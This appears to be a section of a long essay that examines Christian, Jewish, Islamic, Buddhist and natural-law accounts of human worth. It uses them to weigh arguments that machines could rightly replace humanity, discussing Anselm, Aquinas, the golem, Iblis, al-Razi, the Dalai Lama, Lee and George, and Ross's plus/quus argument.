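One old Christian belief looks like a precedent for succession. Anselm held that God intended heaven to have a fixed, perfect number of inhabitants, that some of the angels fell, and that God replaces them with human beings. Anselm calls these people "substitutes for the angels". *Cur homo?* (Novotný 2014) is a book-length history of the belief. A successionist might argue that if God has already filled places left by one kind of mind with another, machines could one day take the place of humans.

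The details don't help the successionist much. Humans were less intelligent than the fallen angels they replaced. The fallen angels had lost their places through their own wrongdoing, and the good angels kept theirs. Anselm also considers the possibility that there were too few angels from the start, in which case God made humans partly to complete the number and not just to restore it. Alan of Lille, a twelfth-century theologian, rejected the replacement theory altogether. He thought that every level of creation, including matter, should enter heaven through human beings.

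Still, humans have also done much wrong, so it is fair to ask why God should not fill their places too. Athanasius and Anselm would answer that God has already chosen to restore them. An editor's note to Athanasius quotes a more general principle of Anselm's, that it would be quite unlike God to let any rational nature perish completely. Angelic nature did not perish, since many angels stayed loyal. The principle applies equally to all rational creatures, so it would also cover machines if they came to have a rational nature.

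### Need, rank and favour

If God became human because humans were in trouble, the Incarnation may be evidence of their need rather than their value. A doctor who sits up all night with a patient is not ranking him above his healthy neighbours. Aquinas agrees about human nature in general, so anyone who cites the Incarnation to prove that humans outrank every possible mind is claiming more than Aquinas does.

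But a case against AI succession doesn't need to rank human nature above other natures. It needs only the claim that the existence of something better does not make humans disposable. A master who buys delicacies for a sick servant is evidently not looking to replace him. Aquinas also does not explain God's taking on human nature by its need alone, since he requires dignity as well. And the Incarnation is held to be permanent, which makes God like a doctor who does more than treat an illness and moves into the patient's house for good.

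Some theologians reject the premise. Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who taught a generation after Aquinas, thought that the Son would have become human even if nobody had sinned. On that view God wanted the union for its own sake, so the comparison with a doctor no longer fits. Christians have never settled the question, so an argument that works only if Scotus is right will not persuade all of them.

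### Whether God could take on another nature too

In *Whether one Divine Person can assume two human natures*, Aquinas asks if the Son could become a second man while remaining the first. He answers yes, because nothing created can exhaust an infinite power. The result would be one person with two human natures, roughly as a man wearing two coats is still one man. The article concerns a second *human* nature, but its reasoning seems to extend to other natures. Aquinas says elsewhere in the *Summa* that God could create a new angelic nature already joined to himself. He calls only human nature "assumable", meaning that it alone is suited to the union, not that God lacks the power to assume another. Likewise, he says, calling a disease incurable does not mean that God could not cure it.

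Modern theologians have debated the same possibility for intelligent life on other planets. In the 1950s E. L. Mascall, an Anglican priest, saw no fundamental reason why the Son should not unite other rational natures to himself. Brian Hebblethwaite, another Anglican, argued in 2001 that this is impossible, because Jesus and an incarnate Martian would each be the same person as God the Son, and therefore the same person as each other, even if they met and talked. Aquinas's comparison with two coats is meant to answer this sort of difficulty, but it succeeds only if a human life is enough like a coat, and he admits that the comparison does not fit in every respect.

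On Hebblethwaite's view, the Incarnation sets humanity apart from every other kind of creature, including any machine person, while on Mascall's it does so only as far as anyone knows. Aquinas's two conditions would not clearly exclude machines. A machine without a mind would fail the first, as a stone does, but one that could really know and love God would meet it. As for the second, such a machine would not inherit Adam's sin, but it might do wrong itself, and if it could also reconsider and repent, it would resemble a fallen human more than a fallen angel.

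But an incarnation among machines would not cancel the one among humans. On Gregory's account, the Son keeps his human nature forever, and taking on another nature would not require him to give it up. So the Incarnation can support a lasting place for humanity even if it doesn't show that only humans have one.

### What it offers to people who do not believe it

An argument from the Incarnation persuades only people who believe it happened. Anselm tried to reach a wider audience. In the preface to *Cur Deus Homo* (EWTN), he undertakes to reason with unbelievers as if nothing were known of Christ, and to show that God intended human beings for a happy immortality "both in body and in soul" that nobody could attain without a God-man. But he still assumes a God who made humans for a purpose and to whom sinners owe a debt. At best, his argument would persuade someone who believes in such a God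 but has doubts about Jesus.

Atheists can use the example of angels more easily, since a thought experiment does not require angels to exist. Anyone can imagine minds better than human ones and see that being better does not, without some further premise, entitle them to take humanity's place. But an atheist cannot use the positive reason for humanity to have a lasting place, because that reason depends on what God did.

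Nor can Jews and Muslims, who believe that God created human beings but deny that he ever became one.

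## Jewish, Islamic and Buddhist accounts of human standing

Jews and Muslims believe that God made human beings and gave them a special place among his creatures. Each tradition also has an old story about a rival to human beings: an artificial man in the Jewish story, and a spirit made of fire who thinks himself better than Adam in the Muslim one. Buddhists also think it is very fortunate to be human, but their reasons don't involve a creator or a human essence.

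### One life and a whole world

The Mishnah is a collection of Jewish law that rabbis compiled around 200 CE. In one passage (Sanhedrin 4:5), they lay down how judges should warn witnesses in a trial that may end in an execution. A witness who gets a dispute about money wrong can pay compensation. In a capital case he must answer for the blood of the accused and of all the descendants the accused would have had. The rabbis add that God created Adam alone to teach that whoever destroys one life has, in effect, destroyed a whole world, and whoever saves one life has saved a world. (Some manuscripts have "one life from Israel", but everyone descends from Adam, so the wider version fits the argument better.)

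They give other reasons. Because all people share an ancestor, nobody can tell a neighbour, "My father was greater than yours." God also stamps every person with Adam's die, yet no two people are alike, whereas the coins a human mint strikes from one die are all the same.

The rabbinic teaching that each person is a whole world strongly affirms the great worth of every human being. It also complicates the claim that ten contented digital minds outweigh one human life, since it isn't obvious how to trade one world for ten others. Engineers can copy software exactly, so a thousand copies of one program are more like identical coins from a mint than like Adam's descendants, who all differ. But the rabbis were not comparing humans with other kinds of mind, and their argument does not show that a machine could never be a world too.

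### The man who did not answer

The story of the artificial man comes from the Babylonian Talmud, a work built around the Mishnah. Sefaria's *The Golem* prints the passage (Sanhedrin 65b), in which the fourth-century rabbi Rava says that righteous people could create a world if they wished. He then creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no reply. Zeira realises that one of the sages made the creature and tells it, "Return to your dust." In the next lines, two other rabbis who study a book of creation every Friday make a calf and eat it.

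Later Jews called such an artificial man a golem. Nobody in the Talmud accuses Zeira of murder, and nobody explains why not. Perhaps the creature's silence showed that it lacked something, or perhaps it had no protection because no woman had given birth to it. The difference matters now because a chatbot would have answered Zeira, even though no woman gave birth to it either.

In *Chakham Tzvi 93*, Tzvi Ashkenazi (1656–1718), a rabbi in Amsterdam also called Hakham Tzvi, asked whether a golem could count toward the quorum of ten that Jews need for certain prayers. People said that his ancestor Elijah of Chelm had made a golem. A verse in which God is to be sanctified "within the children of Israel" was a reason to exclude golems. But there was also a teaching that whoever raises an orphan counts as the orphan's parent. The Bible mentions five sons of Michal, although her sister Merav bore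 them, and the rabbis explained that Michal had brought them up. If someone can become a parent without giving birth, perhaps what a righteous man makes is his child too, and therefore an Israelite.

Ashkenazi settled the question from Zeira's behaviour, in three steps:

1. Destroying the golem was not murder. Most translators render Genesis 9:6 as "Whoever sheds the blood of man, *by* man shall his blood be shed", but the Hebrew can also mean "*in* man". Ashkenazi took the verse to cover only a human being who was formed inside another, as a fetus is in its mother.
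2. Even so, Zeira should not have destroyed something useful, and a tenth man for prayers would have been useful.
3. Zeira did destroy it, so a golem cannot count towards the ten.

Ashkenazi took the point about murder from the verse, and used Zeira's behaviour only to settle the question about prayer. People often shorten this argument in a way that changes it. *Of Monsters and Minyans*, in Jewish Journal, for example, says he concluded that the creature had never been fully human because Zeira was not considered a murderer. Ashkenazi also mentioned that the verse has other interpretations, so the claim that anyone may kill a being not born of a woman, which is the part that matters for machines, rests on an optional reading of one preposition.

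Talmudic rabbis had used that reading to extend the law of murder to fetuses, but Ashkenazi used it to exclude someone who was not formed in a womb. Strictly applied, it would also exclude Adam, even though the same verse forbids killing because God made man in his image.

The ruling about prayer shows much less, because children and non-Jews don't count towards the ten either, and nobody infers that their lives are worth less. A writer in The Jewish Link (2025) finds Ashkenazi's reasoning "hardly rigorous" and wonders why he asked at all, since a golem is plainly neither a person nor a Jew. Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, also thought the answer clear. Bais HaVaad reports that Emden excluded the golem because of something it could not do, not because of where it came from.

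### Jewish writers on conscious robots

Mois Navon, an engineer who teaches at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, rejects the requirement of human birth. In *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy* (2025), he lists many things that Jewish commentators have identified with the image of God, including reason, free will, dominion, creativity and relationship. He argues that nearly all of them are faculties of the soul (*neshama*), which he equates with human-level consciousness.

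Navon then distinguishes a human, who needs a human body as well as a soul, from a person, who needs only the soul. The distinctive sign of this soul is moral intelligence, the ability to tell good from evil. A robot with such a soul would be a person of another species, with the same moral duties as a human and the same protection from being killed, though it could not marry a human.

He has some support among rabbis. Asher Weiss, discussing laboratory-grown meat, held that how a thing was made does not affect what it is. J. David Bleich suggests that the authorities who required human birth were thinking only of creatures without reason, and so would have accepted one that could reason. This is doubtful in Ashkenazi's case, because he based his opinion on whether a creature came from a womb and never mentioned the golem's lack of reason.

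Zeira's conversation with the golem looks like an early version of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human through conversation. Navon accepts that language models have made such a test inadequate. He suggests that Zeira could somehow detect a hidden potential for speech, or that Zeira already knew his friends had made the creature and spoke to it only to make sure. Both explanations clear Zeira of carelessness without offering a method that anyone could use today.

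For doubtful cases, Navon relies on the Jewish legal rule that someone unsure whether a biblical commandment applies should take the stricter course. He argues that if there is reasonable doubt about whether a machine has human-level consciousness, people must treat it as a full person, because they might otherwise commit murder. He does not think this applies to present systems, which he calls mindless, and he warns that treating them as persons could lead people to neglect or even sacrifice humans for their sake.

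The weak point in Navon's argument is that it equates the soul with consciousness. He holds that a baby born without most of its brain and a person in an irreversible coma both have souls, because a human mother bore them. In effect he has two tests, birth for humans and consciousness for everything else. Together they include every human being without excluding machines in principle. But if a human can have a soul without showing any sign of consciousness, that raises the question of whether something else could be conscious and have no soul.

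Earlier rabbis disagreed about whether an artificial body could have a soul. Moses Cordovero, a sixteenth-century mystic, did not believe that anyone could bring a soul down into one. Meir Abulafia, in medieval Spain, thought that God would supply the soul if the maker were perfectly righteous, but neither man believed that a human being could make a soul.

Officials have also had to deal with machines that nobody seriously considers persons. *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks* describes a patent application for inventions attributed to a robot. Michael Vigoda, director of the Jewish Law Division at Israel's Ministry of Justice, compared AI to fruit, honey, pigeons, servants and other examples in the legal sources, and concluded that whatever an AI invents belongs to the AI's creator.

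Jewish writers disagree about what sets humans apart. Ashkenazi treats being born human as decisive, at least for the law of murder, while Navon also bases equal standing on a capacity that a machine might one day have. Even on Navon's view, a robot with that capacity would be humanity's equal, and the case for AI succession requires more than equality.

### Adam, the angels and Iblis

In the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he is about to place a *khalifa* on the earth (2:30). Translators usually render the word as "vicegerent" or "trustee", someone who looks after something on another's behalf. The angels object that human beings will cause corruption and shed blood, while they praise God. God answers, without denying the charge, that he knows what they do not. He then teaches Adam the names of all things and commands the angels to bow to him.

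God gives humans this role even though the angels, whose conduct is better, complain about theirs. But humans are not guaranteed to keep it. *Khalifa* can also mean "successor", and some early commentators thought that humans had taken over the earth from the jinn, spirits who had ruined it. Elsewhere in the Qur'an, Muhammad's listeners learn that God could remove them and bring a new creation in their place (14:19). A Muslim therefore cannot argue that humanity is irreplaceable, but can say that a trustee, like the holder of the royal office in Genesis, may not hand over his charge on his own authority.

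Only Iblis, the devil of the Qur'an, refuses to bow to Adam. He says he is better because God made him from fire and Adam from clay (7:12), and God expels him. A successionist who thought silicon deserved to rule because it is faster than brain tissue would make the same mistake of judging rank by material, and so would a human who thought flesh superior to silicon. The story is less clear about whether fire is better than clay, since God punishes Iblis for refusing to obey. Critical Muslim's *The Fire of AI* applies the story to people instead. It compares AI to the fire that tempted Iblis, because AI's makers may be arrogant enough to think they can command it.

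Another verse (17:70) is more explicit about rank. In it, God has honoured the children of Adam and preferred them over "much" or "many" of the things he created, rather than all of them. *Artificial Intelligence on the Axis of Religion*, from Turkey's state religious authority, Diyanet, takes the verse to mean that humans are superior to most creatures because of their intelligence and will. This reading treats God's honour as a reward for abilities, and a machine might come to have more of those abilities. Ramin (2024), in *Astrotheology*, concludes that the Qur'an does not explicitly state whether humans are the noblest of creatures.

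Medieval Muslim theologians argued at length about whether humans could rank above angels. Most members of the Ash'ari school, a leading school of Sunni theology, ranked prophets and righteous humans above the angels. They reasoned that humans have to struggle against desire in order to obey God, while angels obey without effort. Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210), a major figure in the school, rejected this in his last major work. He pointed out that a baker works much harder for his food than a king does, but nobody thinks this puts the baker above the king.

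Al-Razi held that the highest angels are superior to humans because they never tire of worship, forget or make mistakes, and have no bodies to distract them. In his view, only the lower angels, who work on earth, bowed to Adam, and Adam's trusteeship covers only the earth. Others, such as al-Taftazani in the fourteenth century, thought the evidence too weak to settle the question.

The theologian Shoaib Malik applies this debate to intelligent aliens. In *Houston, al-Rāzī Has a Problem* (2025), he argues that al-Razi ranks beings by their qualities rather than their species, so some aliens might rank above humans. Hamza Karamali, another contemporary Muslim scholar, disagrees because he thinks the trusteeship and the attention the Qur'an gives to humans rule out higher-ranking aliens.

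If one extends al-Razi's reasoning to AI, a machine that never tired or forgot would have two of the qualities he admired. It would still need to worship God and be close to him, and more computing power would not provide either. Al-Razi also accepted that God had put humans in charge of the earth although superior minds already existed. So, like Aquinas, he gives no support to the idea that a better mind is entitled to humanity's place.

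### Muslim writers on AI

Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, criticises AI from a Muslim perspective in *The Future and the Artificial* (2024). The paper compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who made ropes and staffs look like living snakes and impressed people by hiding how the trick worked. Chaudhary thinks AI companies do something similar, because users see a fluent assistant but not the data centres and human labour behind it.

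Chaudhary also compares AI to the golden calf. A man called al-Samiri persuaded the Israelites to melt down their valuables and make an idol, which they worshipped because it seemed to low. Chaudhary argues that companies now melt down humanity's books and art into training data, and that some people revere the product because it talks. He condemns the ambition to fill the cosmos with computational "life" as megalomaniacal, because life belongs to God. In practice, he demands only that individuals and communities be able to refuse AI without suffering for it.

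If Chaudhary is right, machines that replaced humanity would be an elaborate imitation of life with nobody there. But his own example limits the argument, because in the story of the sorcerers God does bring a piece of wood, the staff of Moses, to life. The story counts against the sorcerers' power to create life, but not against the possibility that an artificial thing could be alive if God wanted it to be.

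Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, contrasts Chaudhary with more hopeful writers such as Malik, who treats AI as an intellectual provocation and considers whether an "iMufti" could contribute to Islamic legal scholarship. Abdelnour emphasises the heart (*qalb*), which Muslims traditionally regard as the centre of feeling and of moral and spiritual understanding. He argues that an AI system cannot lead prayers, however well it recites, because the prayer leader must have intention, reverence and awareness of God.

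On Abdelnour's account, current machines do not practice religion at all, because recitation without intention is not worship. But he treats their lack of consciousness as settled and gives no test for whether a later machine had acquired a heart in his sense.

Of the Muslim responses, Yusuf Çelik's *Answering Divine Love* (2023) deals most directly with a superior machine. Çelik returns to the angels' question about why God would make humans when he already had flawless servants. Older Sunni commentators pointed to human knowledge and stewardship, but Çelik expects artificial superintelligence to take away both distinctions. He looks for a better answer in Ibn al-'Arabi, a mystic who died in 1240. On this account, humans, as fragile creatures who need God, can respond to his love by imitating virtues such as mercy and forgiveness, which often defy calculation.

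Çelik thinks that a superintelligence would already respond to God's love in part, but would have to develop traits such as vulnerability and forgiveness before it could respond as fully as humans can. Faster processing or greater power would not help it do this. A very vulnerable and forgiving machine might therefore qualify, while some infants might not, because they are extremely vulnerable but have not yet forgiven anyone.

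Muslim theologians disagree about whether humans cause their own actions, and *Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026) applies this dispute to machines. The Mu'tazili school held that they do, while Ash'aris held that God creates every human act. A Mu'tazili can say that people are real agents and computers are not. For an Ash'ari, neither produces anything independently of God, so the difference must lie elsewhere, perhaps in God's decision to hold humans responsible.

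The Qur'anic story suggests that human standing rests on a role, since God appoints humans as trustees. Diyanet and Çelik, in different ways, base it on capacities. None of these Muslim writers treats being human as enough by itself, and Iblis's argument from fire and clay gives them a reason to be wary of doing so.

### A rare opportunity to awaken

For Buddhists, being human is a temporary condition. Beings die and are reborn as gods, humans, animals, ghosts or inhabitants of hells, in a cycle with no known beginning. Buddhist gods are long-lived and powerful, but they did not create the world and eventually die. In early Buddhist scriptures, the Buddha compares the chance of regaining a human birth after a fall into the lower realms to the chance that a blind turtle, surfacing once a century, will put its head through a yoke drifting on the ocean.

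In Buddhism, a human birth is precious because it offers a good chance of awakening, the understanding that ends craving and the cycle of rebirth. Animals are too dull to practise, and beings in hell are in too much pain. The gods have intelligence and leisure but are so comfortable that they seldom see any need to escape. Humans suffer enough to want a way out and usually have enough freedom to look for one.

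The Buddhist account of a person gives no support to the idea of a fixed human nature that must last forever. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, an ancient Buddhist dialogue, the monk Nagasena asks the king whether his chariot is the axle, the wheels or the frame. It is none of these, and there is no chariot apart from them. Nagasena says the same is true of a person, whom Buddhists analyse into a body, feelings, perceptions, mental habits and moments of consciousness.

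So Buddhists value an opportunity that depends on having certain capacities in certain circumstances. The first Buddhist precept forbids killing any living being, so they don't conclude that humans are disposable. But the precept also protects animals, and it would protect a machine that could suffer.

### Whether consciousness could enter a computer

In 1987 the Dalai Lama, the leading figure of Tibetan Buddhism, met with a group of scientists at his home in exile in Dharamsala, India. Tricycle describes the resulting book, *Gentle Bridges* (1992). Jeremy Hayward, one of its editors, asked whether every moment of awareness must follow from an earlier one. The Dalai Lama replied, in an exchange reproduced on the website Alamut, that no awareness can arise without a connection to a previous stream of it. But he could not "totally rule out" that such a stream might enter a computer if the physical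 conditions and karma (the lasting effects of past actions) were right. Laughing, he suggested that a scientist who had spent his whole life working on computers might be reborn in one.

The laughter is a reason not to treat this as settled doctrine, but the principle behind it is serious. Elsewhere in the book, which Hayward and Varela edited, the Dalai Lama says that matter can be a "cooperative cause" of consciousness but never its main cause. Soil is roughly this kind of cause for a tree, because it helps a seed grow but does not become a tree without one. He also relates the idea to existing beliefs about birth. Visionary Fiction Alliance's *Visionary Fiction and Transhumanism, Part 1* quotes him as saying that in certain kinds of birth, a continuum of consciousness enters matter that did not produce it. Buddhists traditionally recognise births from moisture and births with no parents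 at all, so they have no reason to share Ashkenazi's concern with the womb.

On this view, an engineer could build a home for a mind but could not make the mind itself. In 1950 Turing similarly suggested to his religious critics that people who built thinking machines would be providing "mansions" for souls that God creates. The Dalai Lama's version does not require God. It implies that any conscious machine would continue a stream of awareness that had existed before, possibly as a human being. Conscious AI successors would then be former humans and animals in new bodies, more than they would be humanity's children.

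But nothing guarantees that a stream of consciousness would enter a computer, however intelligently it behaved. The Dalai Lama said that only time would tell whether a computer could support one, and he did not explain how an observer would know. If no stream of consciousness ever entered a computer, a world populated only by machines would contain nobody who could suffer or reach awakening.

Other Buddhists start from buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori argued in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974) that robots have it. His view has precedents in East Asia, where the eighth-century Chinese monk Zhanran taught that even plants and stones have buddha-nature. Tibetan Buddhists generally attribute it only to sentient beings. Mori's view is more favorable to robots, but it does not rank them above people, and if stones also have buddha-nature, having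 it does not show that a robot is conscious.

The traditional Buddhist view of the gods may matter more for AI succession than either of these theories. Some successionists imagine vast numbers of digital minds living long and pleasant lives. Buddhists have long believed that the gods live like this, and that they are worse placed than humans to reach awakening because contentment leaves them with little reason to seek it.

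## Natural law and worth grounded in a rational nature

The natural-law tradition derives moral norms from the goods proper to human nature. Its philosophers think a human being is a single thing with a definite nature, whereas Buddhists analyse a person into parts that come and go. Natural-law philosophers also think this nature gives everyone the same basic worth. Many of them are Catholics who learned the idea from Thomas Aquinas, but they present it as something anyone can work out by reasoning alone. If they are right, their argument should persuade even people who reject both Genesis and the Incarnation.

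### One substance of body and soul

Aquinas took from Aristotle the view that a living thing is matter with a certain form. This form is its soul, which makes it an oak or a dog instead of a heap of chemicals. In this sense plants have souls too, which enable them to grow and reproduce. Animals can also sense and desire. Humans can do all this and also understand and choose. Aquinas insists that each person has only one soul, which enables them both to digest food and to do geometry.

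Edward Feser, a contemporary follower of Aquinas, argues that intellectual and bodily activity are both essential to a human being. On his view, the intellect survives death but can't do much without the senses and imagination, so Feser (2017) compares death to a "full body amputation". This view also implies that uploading as Moravec imagined it, with a robot surgeon copying a brain while removing it, would kill the patient and leave behind a machine. The Vatican's 2025 document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, also draws on Aquinas's account of human nature.

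Each kind of living thing also has its own way of doing well. A human being needs more than the light and water an oak needs. Robert P. George, a legal philosopher at Princeton, describes natural law theory as an account of what makes up the well-being of human persons and their communities. In *Natural Law, God, and Human Rights*, George (2010) says its first principle is that people should choose in ways compatible with a will towards "integral human fulfillment". In *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject of Rights*, Lee (2017) lists life and health, knowledge, aesthetic experience and harmony with other people among the things worth having for their own sake.

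Aquinas denied that the brain is the organ of understanding in the way that the eye is the organ of sight. He knew that brain injuries can stop people thinking, and explained this by saying that the intellect always works with images, which depend on bodily organs. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, compares such an injury to damage to a written sentence. If someone smudges the ink, readers may lose the meaning, although the meaning was never the same thing as the ink. Aquinas also had a religious interest in concluding that understanding has no bodily organ. Foster, in *Aquinas on the Immateriality of the Intellect*, points out that this conclusion supports Aquinas's argument that the soul cannot decay, and so the Christian belief in immortality.

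### The argument from a rational nature

Patrick Lee, a bioethicist at Franciscan University of Steubenville, and George give the best-known modern version of the argument about worth. In outline, the reasoning of Lee and George (2008), in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, is as follows:

1. People may use and destroy some living things, such as wheat and harmful bacteria, but not others. Some feature must separate the two groups.
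2. This feature cannot come in degrees, because beings with more of it would then have more worth, and human beings would not be equal.
3. So the feature must be the kind of thing that a being is.
4. The kind that matters is a being with a rational nature, which means a natural capacity for conceptual thought, deliberation and free choice.
5. Every human being has this natural capacity, including those who cannot use it now and those who never will.
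6. Therefore every human being has full and equal worth.

Lee and George defend the second premise by attacking Peter Singer's view that interests are what count. They say his principle implies that if a young rat has a slightly worse toothache than a child, we should treat the rat first. They also quote the philosopher Richard Arneson, who observed that a creative genius has richer interests than an average person, just as a person has richer interests than a baboon. Anyone who ranks humans above baboons on this basis seems to have a reason to rank geniuses above everyone else.

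One reply to this draws on John Rawls, who noted in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that every point inside a circle is equally inside it, although some are nearer the centre. Similarly, everyone above some modest level of reasoning might have equal worth, however much they differ above it. Lee answers that any such level is arbitrary, because it picks out one stage in the development of a power that the individual had all along. It would also exclude infants, unless it were set low enough to include many animals.

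The third premise bears directly on AI succession. Lee and George argue that persons are valuable themselves and are not mere vehicles for something else valuable, such as intelligence or pleasure. If they were vehicles, killing a child would be acceptable whenever it enabled the parents to have two more. The argument for replacing one human being with ten contented digital minds also assumes that persons are vehicles. Someone who agrees with Lee and George about the child should therefore distrust that argument, even if the digital minds are persons too.

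### Capacities that nobody is using

The argument depends most on its fifth premise. A newborn baby cannot deliberate, so "capacity" has to mean something other than present ability. Lee gives the example of Jane, an eighteen-year-old student who says she can run a marathon if she trains for eight or ten weeks. She cannot run one this afternoon, but her claim is true, while the same claim about a goldfish would be false. Lee calls this a radical capacity, from the Latin for "root". A being has such a capacity because of its nature, even if it must grow, learn or recover before it can use it.

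Lee argues that everyone already relies on this idea when they think about people in comas. A woman who will be unconscious for several weeks cannot reason, yet killing her would be murder. An opponent may say that she keeps her rights because she was conscious before. So Lee imagines a brain disease that permanently wipes out all of a patient's memories and skills. The patient will wake up, but will have to learn to walk and talk again. Killing him would still be wrong, and Lee thinks the clearest reason is that the patient, like an infant, has a nature directed towards a rational life.

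Lee treats dementia similarly. He holds that a healthy old woman and one with advanced Alzheimer's disease differ in degree, whereas a corpse is a different kind of thing. He thinks it unjust to treat individuals of the same kind in radically different ways because of a difference of degree, so he concludes that the woman with dementia keeps all her rights.

### McMahan's objection

The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks this kind of argument fails for the hardest cases. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he argues that an individual's moral status must depend on what that individual is like. Some human beings are born with brains that will never support reasoning, and their mental lives may never be richer than a dog's. If reason gives humans a higher status, it is difficult to see how these people could acquire that status because *other* humans can reason, just as a child doesn't earn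 a music prize because the rest of the family plays well. Likewise, if one remarkable dog learned to deliberate, it would be unfair to disregard that ability because dogs generally lack it.

Lee and George can agree with most of this. They say explicitly that belonging to the human species is not itself the criterion of worth. In their view, each human being has his or her own rational nature, so impaired people do not get their worth from their relatives. McMahan's question then becomes whether someone whose brain could never support reasoning has a natural capacity for it.

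Lee's examples don't settle that question, because Jane can train and the patient with the new brain disease will recover. Lee can therefore say that killing the patient would take away his whole future as a rational being, but a child who will never reason has no such future.

An Aristotelian can reply that lacking a capacity is different from being deprived of it. A stone can't see, but it isn't blind, because it isn't the kind of thing that ought to have sight. Likewise, a human being who will never reason has suffered a misfortune that a healthy dog has not, and this makes sense only if reasoning belongs to her nature. The reply is reasonable, but McMahan can accept that such a person is deprived of something and still deny that she therefore has the capacity to reason in some sense.

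Aquinas's view of the intellect offers a stronger reply. If understanding is a power of the soul and the brain only supplies the material for it, a child with a severely damaged brain has the power but cannot use it, like a pianist without a piano. The capacity then belongs to the individual child, as McMahan requires. This would also explain why Lee and George say that impediments may keep people from developing their natural capacity "at least in this life". McMahan doesn't believe in such a soul, so the natural-law philosopher has to show that thinking is not wholly physical. The same claim would exclude machines from having a rational nature.

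### Plus and quus

James Ross, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to show exactly that. Simplified, the argument of Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, has two premises:

1. Formal thinking, such as adding or drawing a logical inference, is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So formal thinking is not a wholly physical process.

Ross calls a process determinate if there is a fact about exactly which rule it follows, to the exclusion of every other rule. Someone who is really adding, for example, is not also doing something that merely resembles addition. This sense of "determinate" has nothing to do with free will or quantum mechanics.

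For the second premise Ross borrows an example from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke, an American logician, invented a function called "quus":

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Here is how it compares with ordinary addition:

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 52 and 3 | 55 | 55 |
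| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Suppose nobody has entered a number as large as 57 into a certain calculator. Every answer it has given fits both addition and quus, so its record does not settle which one it computes. If somebody now enters 68 + 57 and gets 125, that rules out quus, but not a similar function that departs from addition at a million. Ross describes one that adds 1 to the answer only after a number so large that the difference would not show up within the expected life of the universe. Some rival function will fit any finite record, however long. Even an infinite record might not be enough, because two functions can agree on all even numbers and differ on odd ones.

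If the calculator displays 5 instead, the owner will say it is broken. Kripke points out that this assumes it was supposed to add, since a machine built to compute quus would be working correctly. The owner could ask the designer which function it was for, but then the answer comes from the designer's intention, not from the machine.

An obvious response is that inspecting the calculator's mechanism would show which function it computes. A machine that computed quus would need a part that checks whether a number has reached 57, and this one has no such part. That is a good reason to reject quus in particular, but Ross replies that the problem remains however minutely one describes the mechanism. Ordinary computer hardware gives him some support. An adding circuit with eight binary digits cannot display a number above 255, after which it starts again from 0, so for 200 + 60 it gives 4. Two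 engineers may agree about every wire in the circuit and still disagree about whether it has failed to add or has correctly computed a function whose numbers go round like the hours on a clock.

People also have limits, since nobody can add numbers too long to keep track of. Ross thinks these limits do not change what a person is doing when they add. Someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. He thinks the whole rule is present in the single case because the person understands what adding is. A calculator lacks this understanding, so it "adds the way puppets walk".

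### Why Ross thinks that people really add

Kripke used quus to raise a more alarming doubt. His imaginary sceptic asks how you know that *you* have always meant plus by "plus". If you recall saying to yourself "I mean addition", the sceptic asks what you meant by "addition". The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means by anything.

Ross thinks it cannot be true that people never really add. To deny that they do, a sceptic must know exactly what adding is, and that is already a determinate thought. The sceptic also needs a valid argument, but someone who only approximates valid reasoning never gives one. Saying that we merely simulate addition would mean giving up logic and mathematics too, a loss Ross calls "astronomical".

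Feser adds that the sceptic's doubt applies to mental pictures, which are ambiguous. Hardly anyone can picture a figure with 1,000 sides clearly enough to tell it from one with 1,002, yet anyone who can count understands the difference. In Aquinas's terms, the picture belongs to the imagination, which is bodily, while the understanding belongs to the intellect. A pattern of brain activity would be as ambiguous as the picture, even if it happened to be circular when the person thought about circles.

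If Ross is right, a computer never does any formal thinking, even when it prints theorems, because it is wholly physical. Ross believed that all thought is determinate in the same way as formal thinking, though he admitted that this is harder to show for hopes and intentions than for sums. If that is also true, a computer cannot think at all, so it has no natural capacity for thought and therefore no rational nature.

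### Dillard's criticism

Peter Dillard criticized the argument in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011), and again in 2014 after Feser had defended it. His main objection is that Ross confuses what we can know with what is true. We may not be able to tell from the records whether a calculator adds, but there could still be a fact about whether it does.

Dillard's best example is mitosis, in which a cell divides and each new nucleus gets a copy of the original chromosomes. He invents "schmitosis", which is like mitosis for a huge number of divisions and then produces entirely different chromosomes. Everything a cell has done so far fits both descriptions, but nobody infers from this that there is no fact about whether cells undergo mitosis, or that mitosis is partly immaterial.

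Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, replies that the cases are not parallel, because mitosis doesn't mean anything. He is willing to grant, at least for the sake of argument, that mitosis is a physical process that cannot be reduced to simpler ones. But he says physical facts cannot determine the meaning of a thought.

This is a real difference, but if a rival description does no harm in the case of cells, then a rival description alone cannot show that there is no fact about what a brain is doing. Feser needs a separate reason to think that meaning is special. He may well be right that it is, since it is hard to explain how one lump of matter can be *about* another. But that problem is old and unsolved, and the quus example mostly illustrates it.

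Feser also relies on Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artifacts. A heart has a purpose of its own, so there is a fact about when it is failing, while a computer has only the purposes that people give it. Vincent Torley, commenting on Feser's post, pointed out that this distinction could weaken the argument. The brain is also a natural organ, and if it has purposes of its own, they might settle whether it is adding. Ross would then have shown that a brain is not just a computer, but not that thinking is immaterial. Another commenter replied that no materialist can believe in such purposes. Torley's version would still exclude computers, but it would no longer support the worth of a child with a damaged brain, because the child's capacity was supposed to lie somewhere other than the brain.

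### Whether the doubt also applies to brains

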